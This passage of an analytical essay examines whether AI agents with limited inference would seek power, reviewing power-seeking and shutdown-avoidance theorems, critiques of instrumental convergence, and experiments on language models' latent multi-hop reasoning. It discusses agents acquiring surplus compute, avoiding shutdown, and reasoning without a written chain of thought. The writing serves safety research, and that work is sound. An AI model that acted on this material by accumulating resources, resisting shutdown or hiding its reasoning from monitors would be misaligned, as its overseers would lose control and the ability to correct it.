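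Different parts of one agent can also give conflicting evidence about what it wants. The agents in these games had an "actor", which chose moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come. In the coin game, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it every time it got there. The agent wanted to keep going right, according to a theory that ties desire to action, but it may have wanted to be at the wall if desire is tied to seeing things as good.

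### Making the resource useless

We can test whether an agent wants a resource for its own sake by making the resource useless and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. For example, an agent that wants keys only for opening chests should lose interest in them when there are no chests left to open, while an agent that wants keys for themselves should keep collecting them.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed a related idea into a formal definition of intention that covers instrumental goals. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would be happy not to water them. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, provided that the other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Let *a* be the action the agent takes, *b* an alternative,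 O an outcome of *a*, and EU the expected utility of an action according to the agent's own beliefs. In a simple case, the agent intends O if there is some *b* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O guaranteed).

When an agent acts for several reasons together, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that meets this condition, so that side effects don't count.

Suppose an agent takes machines from the pool. Finishing by morning has a utility of 10, asking for machines subtracts 0.5, and the agent's chance of finishing is 90 percent with the machines and 50 percent without. The expected utility is 8.5 if it takes them and 5 if it doesn't. If the machines were going to arrive anyway, not asking would be worth 9, which is more than 8.5, so the agent intends to get the machines. If another team's job were going to be late anyway, leaving the pool alone would still be worth only 5,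 so the agent doesn't intend to delay that team. This comparison distinguishes the means from the side effect even when the agent is certain that they go together, which the analyses based on what the agent considers possible could not do.

An experimenter usually can't see an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana". When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded. It pursued "monkey" as a means, but it didn't have to discover that means for itself, because they had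 given it the connection in the prompt.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent always makes the best choice after any change the experimenter makes. An agent with limited inference often won't. The agent that requested twenty machines had read the notice saying they would no longer help, but hadn't connected it with its plan. It would have failed the usefulness test even though it had never valued machines for their own sake. If a pursuit continues after the resource becomes useless, the experimenter therefore needs to do more:

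1. Remind the agent that the resource no longer helps. If it stops, it was probably acting on a leftover instrumental desire or plan.
2. If it continues, block the usual way of getting the resource. An agent with a final desire will tend to look for another way, while one with a habit will tend to repeat what it did before or give up.

The key-collecting agent took in only images of the game, so nobody could explain anything to it. Its success in new mazes suggests that its behavior was more flexible than a fixed routine. On the dispositional analysis, it had a final desire for keys, though perhaps only in the way that Radioman wants radios to be on.

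When an agent stops pursuing a resource that has become useless, that can also be misleading. The agents trained on games of 100 steps did not overcollect shields, but they may just have learned to collect them while monsters were around. To show that an agent is acting on a belief about what a resource is for, researchers have to make the resource useless in a way that the agent never encountered in training.

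Telling a model about the change can also affect its behaviour for other reasons. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the word appeared. Similarly, a model that stops seeking a resource after being told it is useless may be reacting to the mention of the resource. A sensible control is to mention the resource without saying that it has become useless.

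Experiments that test whether language models seek resources when doing so is useful make the same kind of comparison, but the test is harder to apply to power than to keys. A key in the maze game only opens a chest, but money, computing power and influence have so many uses that an experimenter can rarely make them useless for everything a model might want. A model that keeps acquiring machines after its calculation has finished may value them for their own sake or want them for the next calculation.

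## Where does the convergence argument assume inference?

The instrumental convergence argument assumes that most capable agents, or the processes that train them, will discover that power is useful. A model that keeps acquiring machines because it may need them for the next job has made a similar discovery about machines. Writers on power-seeking rarely deny this premise, but it is easier to see in some versions of the argument than in others.

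### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021) states the premise openly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he limits the argument to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that these models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

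Strategic awareness comes in degrees. As a rough standard, Carlsmith suggests that a system's models should let it say about as well as a human could what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo doesn't meet this standard because its models cover only the board. A language model might answer both questions well and still lack strategic awareness, because it also has to use what it knows when it plans. The agent that explained the pool to a user and then ignored it in its own planning had this problem on a small scale.

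Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers only strategically aware planners that pursue the wrong objectives. Since power helps with nearly any objective, such a system usually has an incentive to gain it, and its planning puts it "in a position to recognize and respond to" that incentive. He contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This may do a lot of harm, but the system doesn't hack into other computers to do the job better or resist engineers who want to take it off the grid.

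An agent that could recognize an incentive may still fail to do so. It could accurately understand what computing power does, use that understanding to plan every day, and still not consider on a particular occasion whether more would help. Carlsmith claims only that we should expect power-seeking "in general and by default", so a few oversights don't refute him. But anyone who grants that a system is strategically aware has already granted most of the inference, and strategic awareness is the hard part to establish for a real system.

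Carlsmith also considers an argument that relies less on planning and more on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, though he thinks the case is strongest with planning. One of his examples suggests how this other argument might work. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents got rewards only for hiding or seeking, yet they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to them. They may have learned to use the blocks through trial and error, without any agent inferring what the blocks were for.

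Omohundro expected self-improving systems to correct their own reasoning, but only where this didn't take too many resources. An agent with little computing power has to use the reasoning it already has to judge whether a search is worthwhile. The overnight agent didn't know it was missing anything, so it might have seen little reason to search.

### States, rewards and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The model has five parts:

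- The world is always in one of a finite number of *states*. In each state the agent picks an action, which fixes the next state or the probabilities of various next states.
- A *reward function* R gives each state a number, which represents how much the agent's goal favours being there.
- A *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* times as much as one now.
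- A *policy* tells the agent which action to take in every state.
- The *optimal value* of a state, V\*(*s*, γ), is the largest discounted total of rewards that any policy can achieve from it.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average a state's optimal value over many reward functions. They leave out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

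POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Suppose that the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward for one state, or 1/2. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, so its power is the average of the higher of the two rewards, or 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4, and with nine it is 9/10.

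### Permuted rewards

These figures depend on how likely we think each reward function is. If we were sure the agent was rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown would count as the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues want a result that holds without such knowledge, so they take any reward function and consider all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the method in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. Whenever death is best, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best instead.

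The general theorem compares two actions. Suppose the futures that one action opens up include a copy of the other's, with the states relabelled, and that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of these two actions. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more futures as favour the other. That action also tends to lead to states with more power. A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. These agents tend to avoid shutdown whenever they have several other states where they could stay, because a shut-down agent can never move to another state.

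The result isn't true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can keep three final destinations open or go straight to a place that leads to only two of them. Keeping all three open gives it more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But if all three are equally likely to be the best, the direct route is optimal two-thirds of the time.

### What "optimal" includes

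The optimal value of a state is the highest value any policy could achieve from there, whether or not the agent could find that policy. A world with ten states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ policies, which is just over a million. With a hundred states there are about 10⁶⁰. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but any method that always finds the best policy has to follow the consequences of actions as far as they matter. The theorem applies to an agent for which all this work is already done, the planning counterpart of a logically omniscient believer.

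Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to carry over. In an appendix, they point out that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer another definition of power, which uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible policy.

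Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go left or right. Going left leads to two final states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of them takes one exact action each, out of more actions than anyone could try. With the random rewards described above, an optimal agent has more power on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that hasn't found the two special actions has more on the left, 2/3 against 1/2. What counts as seeking power therefore depends on what the agent has worked out. They describe an agent that is still learning about its world, but the definition would apply equally to one that has all the facts and hasn't put them together. They illustrate the definition but don't prove that such agents will tend to seek the power they can use.

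### Three steps without results

Suppose an agent wants to get as much work done as possible. With its present machines it does one unit of work per step. It could instead spend three steps acquiring more machines, doing no work in that time, and then do three units per step. An agent's lookahead is the number of future steps over which it compares its options. With a lookahead of *d*, the agent expects to do *d* units if it keeps working with its present machines. If it acquires more, it expects to do 3(*d* − 3) units, or none if *d* is less than 3.

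| Lookahead | Units from working | Units from acquiring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Work |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Work |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Acquire |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | Acquire |

Over a job of 100 steps, acquiring machines at the start would produce 291 units instead of 100, so the optimal policy acquires them. An agent with a lookahead of 4 makes the same comparison at every step, with the same result, and never acquires any. It has the same goal as an agent with a lookahead of 5, and that goal gives it no reason to avoid having more machines.

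A short lookahead is different from impatience, which the discount rate represents. On an endless job, acquiring is worth 3γ³ times as much as working, so an optimal agent acquires if γ is above about 0.69. If γ is 0.5, the agent cares so little about later work that it is right to carry on with the machines it has, and further thought wouldn't change its mind. If γ is 0.9, acquiring is worth more than twice as much as working. But an agent with that discount rate and a lookahead of 4 would expect about 3.4 from working and 2.2 from acquiring, so it would keep working, which is a mistake by its own standards. Both the impatient agent and the short-sighted one go on working, but the theorem covers only the impatient one.

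A little help can make up for a short lookahead. If somebody takes the first of the three steps for an agent with a lookahead of 4, the agent expects 3(4 − 2) = 6 units from acquiring and 4 from working, so it takes the other two steps itself.

### Agents that choose less than the best

Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it leads to the first set, we can rearrange the rewards so that it leads to the second. If there are *n* separate ways to rearrange them, at least *n* times as many arrangements lead to the second set as to the first. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2 because we can swap the value of death with that of either fruit.

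Many imperfect ways of choosing pass this test. An agent can pick at random among the outcomes that are good enough, or usually pick good outcomes but sometimes make mistakes. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome passes, because death is the worst outcome in only two of the six orders.

One of the methods the theorem covers closely resembles limited inference. The agent draws a few options at random and takes the best of those, so it may overlook nearly all its options. If nine of ten possible outcomes require staying alive, this agent will still choose one of the nine in 90 percent of cases, averaged over all the rearrangements, however few options it draws. The theorem therefore still applies to an agent that overlooks options, if it overlooks them at random.

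But agents are more likely to miss options that take many steps to work out, and gaining power often takes many steps. Turner and Tadepalli's agents choose from the full list of outcomes and can bring about whichever they choose. Even the agent that chooses at random can do this. In a video game, it picks a final screen at random and then plays in a way that reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

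A short-sighted planner can avoid shutdown less often than a far-sighted one. For example, a planner might be at a fork where one path leads straight to shutdown and the other leads along a corridor of three states to three rooms, in any of which it could stay for good. If all the rewards are different, a planner that cares about the long run avoids shutdown in three quarters of the rearrangements of those rewards, because the best of the four places to end up is a room three times out of four. A planner with a lookahead of 1 ignores the rooms' rewards and compares shutdown only with the start of the corridor, so it avoids shutdown in just half of the rearrangements.

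The short-sighted planner is therefore retargetable among the things it can see, but not among the rooms. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over immediate actions alone seems less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about learning with their main example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward placed outside that room could affect what it learned. They conclude that it wasn't retargetable to the rest of the temple. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it trains an agent to stay for a key because the key carries more reward than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards produces an agent that goes for the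 sword.

They suspect that because better algorithms discover more of what is possible, they are generally more retargetable. In 2022, they gave the same explanation for why training agents on ordinary tasks wasn't yet dangerous. Optimal policies would tend to preserve themselves, but the agents of the time could not learn the complicated sequences of actions this required.

Turner and Tadepalli's result removes the assumption that an agent takes the best option, but the options still have to be discovered, either through the agent's reasoning or during its training. The explorer in the temple may go for the sword because it happened to try that in training, and a planner with a lookahead of 4 may acquire machines out of habit if its training included long jobs where acquiring them helped. Someone who uses the theorem to predict power-seeking in a particular model therefore needs evidence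 that the options involving power were discovered in one of these two ways.

### Agents after training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent whose training has already ruled out many goals. They call a goal *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game where the coin was always at the end of the level, wanting to reach the coin and wanting to reach the end are both training-compatible. They then imagine that the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where one of its actions would shut it down. In outline, their argument is:

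1. Training leaves open how much the agent values states it never visited. If we exchange the rewards of two such states, a training-compatible goal remains training-compatible.
2. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly.
3. If shutdown is optimal for a goal, that goal must give shutdown a higher reward than any of these other states. Exchange its reward with one of theirs, and the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.
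4. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* goals that don't. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90 percent.

Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, including that no reward is negative and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that the agent acts optimally for whichever goal it has, so training limits what this agent might want without limiting how well it reasons.

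The argument also requires a discount rate, γ, high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, this holds for states up to 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, but only for states one step away when γ is 0.5.

A short lookahead has a similar effect. If a planner gives equal weight to each of the next *d* steps, the argument requires it to foresee at least two visits to a state, so only states fewer than *d* steps away count, and *n* is smaller. But if the planner can reach a state in one step and stay there, a lookahead of 2 is enough. Declining to shut down can therefore take very little inference when the alternative to shutting down is just to carry on. Acquiring machines took a lookahead of 5, and disabling an off switch well before anyone reaches for it could take more.

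Carrying on has this advantage because this model counts the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving that state's reward forever, so a short-sighted planner has no such reason to avoid shutdown. In both models, limited inference weakens the prediction that agents will accumulate resources more than the prediction that they will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues offer the claim about resources only as a conjecture.

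### Would the agent have had other goals?

Thorstad grants that the agents may be superintelligent. He objects that rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would lead it to do something else.

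The theorem might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values. Thorstad doubts this, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the possible rearrangements of these values rank one of the crimes highest. But that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal, because neither his upbringing nor anything else about him was likely to rearrange his values like that.

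Krakovna and Kramar's result answers part of this objection, because training does leave open how an agent values states it has never visited. But they assume that all training-compatible goals are equally likely, and Thorstad rejects this kind of assumption. The experiments on goal misgeneralization seem to support both sides. Agents did learn unintended goals that fitted their training, but these were simple goals, such as collecting keys or reaching the end of the level, rather than a random sample of all the goals that fitted.

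Thorstad also asks us to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to retire dangerous agents. But a sophisticated agent might instead see that these states are much alike and little different from being shut down, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, which looks more plausible.

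He adds that avoiding shutdown falls well short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that for a goal such as saving the whales.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues more generally that we can conclude little about what agents will pursue without making substantial assumptions about what they desire. According to Thorstad, Gallow places three constraints on these assumptions and finds that very few instrumental goals are convergent under them. Agents may tend to keep their options open, but this isn't a tendency to make those options as secure as possible, and disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns that the thesis becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, since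 that ability is obviously useful.

These objections are independent of the problem of limited inference. If Gallow is right, even a perfect reasoner may find that power over people doesn't serve its goals. But an agent may also fail to notice that such power would serve its goals, even if Gallow is wrong.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, with choices at some points and chance events at others, until it reaches a final outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent access to certain *lotteries*, or sets of probabilities for the outcomes, and the agent has more power at positions that give it a larger range of lotteries. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's final goals by drawing its utilities at random, without favouring any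 outcome in advance.

Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, as it might be for an agent with more money or energy, the agent chooses it with probability 1. It would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

The proofs assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". Such an agent values each position by the best strategy available from it, so extra lotteries can never make a position worse. An agent with limited inference may not know which lotteries a position offers, or may be unable to find the good ones.

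Even for perfect reasoners, differences in power often don't determine the choice, because most real choices gain some lotteries and lose others. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Suppose outcomes the agent likes have utility 1 and the others have utility 0. If it likes every outcome but one, its expected utility is 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. If it likes only one outcome, its expected utility is 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Tarsney uses a case of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to do.

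He thinks this matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in his model would want that power, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. He concedes that if even the most powerful agents have to live among many others and can't hope for anything like absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

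An agent can see that near-absolute power would be useful without working out exactly what it would do with it. But it still has to see a way of getting that power, and a bigger prize can't make up for a lookahead that is too short. Suppose the new machines in the earlier example did a thousand units of work per step instead of three. An agent with a lookahead of 4 would now acquire them, since it would expect 1,000 units instead of 4. An agent with a lookahead of 3 would still expect nothing from acquiring them, even if they did a million. If near-absolute power were a hundred steps away, an agent would have to look more than a hundred steps ahead to pursue it deliberately, unless it could plan in larger steps or already wanted some of the things along the way.

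## How well do language models combine facts they know?

The overnight agent only had to combine two facts, not look far ahead, to see that the pool would help. Researchers study how often real language models miss such connections by asking them two-step questions, such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model has presumably learned these facts from different texts, since few people have had a reason to write about Tesla and radon together. If it knows both facts and still answers incorrectly, it has failed to combine them.

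The number 86 connects Tesla with radon just as "more machines" connects the pool with a faster calculation. But a model can sometimes give the right answer without using the connecting item. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson's name may have appeared near "United States" so often in the training text that a model gives this answer without using the year, 1984, or the model may guess a country that is often the answer. The researchers therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training text.

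### Latent and written reasoning

A model might write "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon" before it answers. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning like this, in English, in a "scratchpad", as Chivers explains in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026). Researchers call this written reasoning chain of thought. If the model has to reply "radon" straight away, any reasoning it does is latent.

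Latent reasoning is harder because of how language models produce text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choose each token by passing the text so far through a fixed series of layers. Once a model has written "86", the number is part of the text, so the model can start again from the first layer to look up the element. A model that answers immediately has to find the number in its earlier layers and the element in its later ones. If it stores the fact about element 86 in an early layer and the fact about Tesla in a late one, it finds the number too late to use it.

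### Where was Russ's spouse born?

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. The study, which involved the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, gave four models extra training on the characters of an imaginary saga. One pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training also included two-step questions with their answers, to teach the models to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on another 243 pairs, for which the training had included only the separate facts.

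The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. If the only problem were the order in which the layers stored the facts, the models should have been right about half the time, because about half the pairs of facts would be in a usable order. The researchers also forced Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, and in another experiment trained it to represent the spouse internally while it processed the question, but neither change helped.

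Llama 3 did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was familiar. For example, it learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and it might already have known who created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the familiar ones, and answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions without writing out any intermediate steps. That is roughly a third of what it would have scored if it had always combined the facts it knew.

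A model can combine separately learned facts latently, but knowing the facts is far from enough to ensure that it will. The result with two invented facts is a very clear case of fragmented belief, since the models could use each fact on its own to answer one question but couldn't use the two together to answer another.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on single facts teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but not to use Hay as the starting point for looking up another fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for a similar explanation, from a small model trained from scratch on symbols. The model learned many single facts, but only some of them also appeared in two-step examples. In terms of the saga, it could learn to say where Russ's spouse was born if Hay's birthplace had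 appeared in other two-step examples, even if Russ's marriage had not. If Hay's birthplace had appeared only as a single fact, the model failed no matter how long it trained.

The researchers looked inside the model and found that its lower layers identified Hay correctly in both cases. The upper layers then had to get from Hay to Showing. They had never needed to do this for a fact that appeared in training only on its own, because when a question is only about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just turn it into output. Extra training that made the upper layers start from internal representations substantially improved the results. So did a looped design, which runs its output through the same layers a second time.

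This may be why Llama 3 did better with Scala than with Showing. People refer to Scala in many roundabout ways in ordinary text, so the model had probably used what it knew about Scala in many combinations.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with English text. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts, but about 1 percent of two-step questions, such as when a certain person's friend was born. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the training text. With the best mixture of added text, the models correctly answered 76 percent of two-step questions about those people, but still almost none about anyone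 else. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

A looped design may not solve the problem by itself. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), both a standard model and a looped one answered almost no two-step questions when the connecting item had not appeared in any two-step training example. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the connecting item to the second loop in the same form as a word in the text. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. But real language models learn to predict every token, and when the new models were trained this way, they got better at the questions and then worse, even though they could still recall both facts.

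All these models had to retrieve at least one fact from memory, whereas the overnight agent had its facts in notes and a list of permissions. A test in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) is closer to the agent's situation. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then names three more people and says only whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing anything first. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on at least a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The models were almost always right about a birth year stated directly. On the two-step version, where guessing would be right a third of the time, only the largest models of the standard type did noticeably better, at about 50 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the statements.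 The ability to combine even two facts without writing out the steps seems to come late in training, although Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn it.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models had become better at combining facts from memory. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions latently, meaning without written reasoning. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were 31 and 7 percent, and for GPT-4, from 2023, about 10 and 4 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini and Opus got these scores when the question was followed by a count from 1 to 300, which contains no reasoning but gives a model more tokens over which to compute. Without the count, Gemini's score on two-step questions fell to 46 percent and Opus's to 17. There is also a small chance that Gemini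 used hidden written reasoning, which users can't switch off.

These models are no longer among the newest. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models up to GPT-5.5, from 2026, on 43 sets of tasks without written reasoning. They estimated how long a person would need for the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. On that trend, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. They thought that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for complex, long-term reasoning about how to gain power.

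OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of this trend by September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is very rough because Astra got nearly everything right on so many of the tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume it would fail them all. Without the imaginary tasks, the estimate is two and a half hours. The results on particular tasks are easier to interpret. On a task that requires following a chain of lookups, GPT-5.5 got 63 percent and Astra got 100 percent, even on chains of ten. On open-ended questions about strategic scheming, which are closer to planning than trivia is, GPT-5.5 got 36 percent and Astra got 85 percent. But Astra solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles.

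Long chains of facts from memory can still defeat Astra. In one series of questions, it had to count the letters in the surname of an inventor who gave a capital city's airport its name, and say which element has that atomic number. The questions identified the capital more or less directly:

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
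| By name | 100% | 30% |
| By its position on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| By its position on the longest river through a named city | 62% | 4% |
| By its position on the longest river through a named physicist's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

A person who knew the facts could work through any of these in a couple of minutes. So on some tasks a model may do latent reasoning that would take a person half an hour, and still fail on chains of facts like these.

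### From facts to means

Seeing that extra machines would help with a calculation takes much less than this, and a recent model could probably do it latently if asked. But a trivia question prompts the model to look for an answer, and its wording indicates which facts to look up. The overnight agent would have had to consider, without being asked, whether it could finish sooner, and then pick out the pool from everything else it knew. A model that answers every two-step question correctly could therefore still overlook a means that nobody had asked about.

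In other ways, combining trivia is harder than finding a means to an end. The facts in a trivia question may be unrelated, like Tesla's age and the periodic table. But a calculation, its deadline and the machines that run it are closely related, and an agent's prompt often includes information about all of them. Balesni and colleagues say the same of the reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as working out how to exploit a flaw in a reward, since the relevant facts may be in the prompt or easier to recall than trivia. They suggest testing directly whether agents can carry out harmful tasks without written reasoning.

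Agents now usually reason in writing, which makes up for most of the weakness in latent reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but got about 97 percent of the multi-step questions right with written reasoning. Written reasoning helps an agent continue a line of thought it has started, but something still has to prompt that line of thought. The overnight agent could have written several pages of ideas for scheduling its calculation without mentioning the pool, if nothing prompted it to think of getting more machines.

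Latent ability also affects how far written reasoning can go. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that takes two latent steps for each written one could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same amount of writing as a model that takes one. It could complete a ten-step chain in five lines, leaving some intermediate conclusions unwritten.

### An argument the models have already read

Language models can also recall conclusions that other people have drawn. Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers have been public for years and have attracted a lot of commentary, so the training text of recent models almost certainly includes the argument that power and resources are useful for nearly any goal. A model can therefore recall this argument and apply it to its own case without having to work it out.

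This resembles the combination that Llama 3 could sometimes make. The agent's task for tonight is new, like Nadia's taste in programming languages, but the usefulness of resources is a familiar fact, like the origin of Scala. Writers have also applied the argument to chess robots, the digits of pi and many other goals. In the experiments by Karmim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, models could combine facts that had already appeared in combinations during training. The comparison is only suggestive, because those models were small and their facts were simple. Still, it gives some reason to think that models will find this argument easier to use than one they have never seen applied.

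Recall can replace most of a long chain of reasoning. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten steps, recalling the conclusion of the first eight raises its chance of completing the chain from about 35 percent to 81 percent. Recall can also make up for a short lookahead. The planner with a lookahead of 4 never acquired more machines because too little of the benefit fell within its lookahead. A model that recalled that extra capacity is worth having on long jobs might acquire more machines without looking ahead at all.

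However, what the model remembers is too general to include the fact that there is a pool, or that the agent has permission to use it. The agent also has to apply the argument to its current task, rather than just recall it as something it once read about AI systems. On the second night, the agent could explain exactly how the pool would help, but didn't think of it while planning. Even if a model applies the argument to itself, it may decide against taking power. It may have learned reasons not to from the same texts, since most people who write about AI systems seeking power regard it as a danger.

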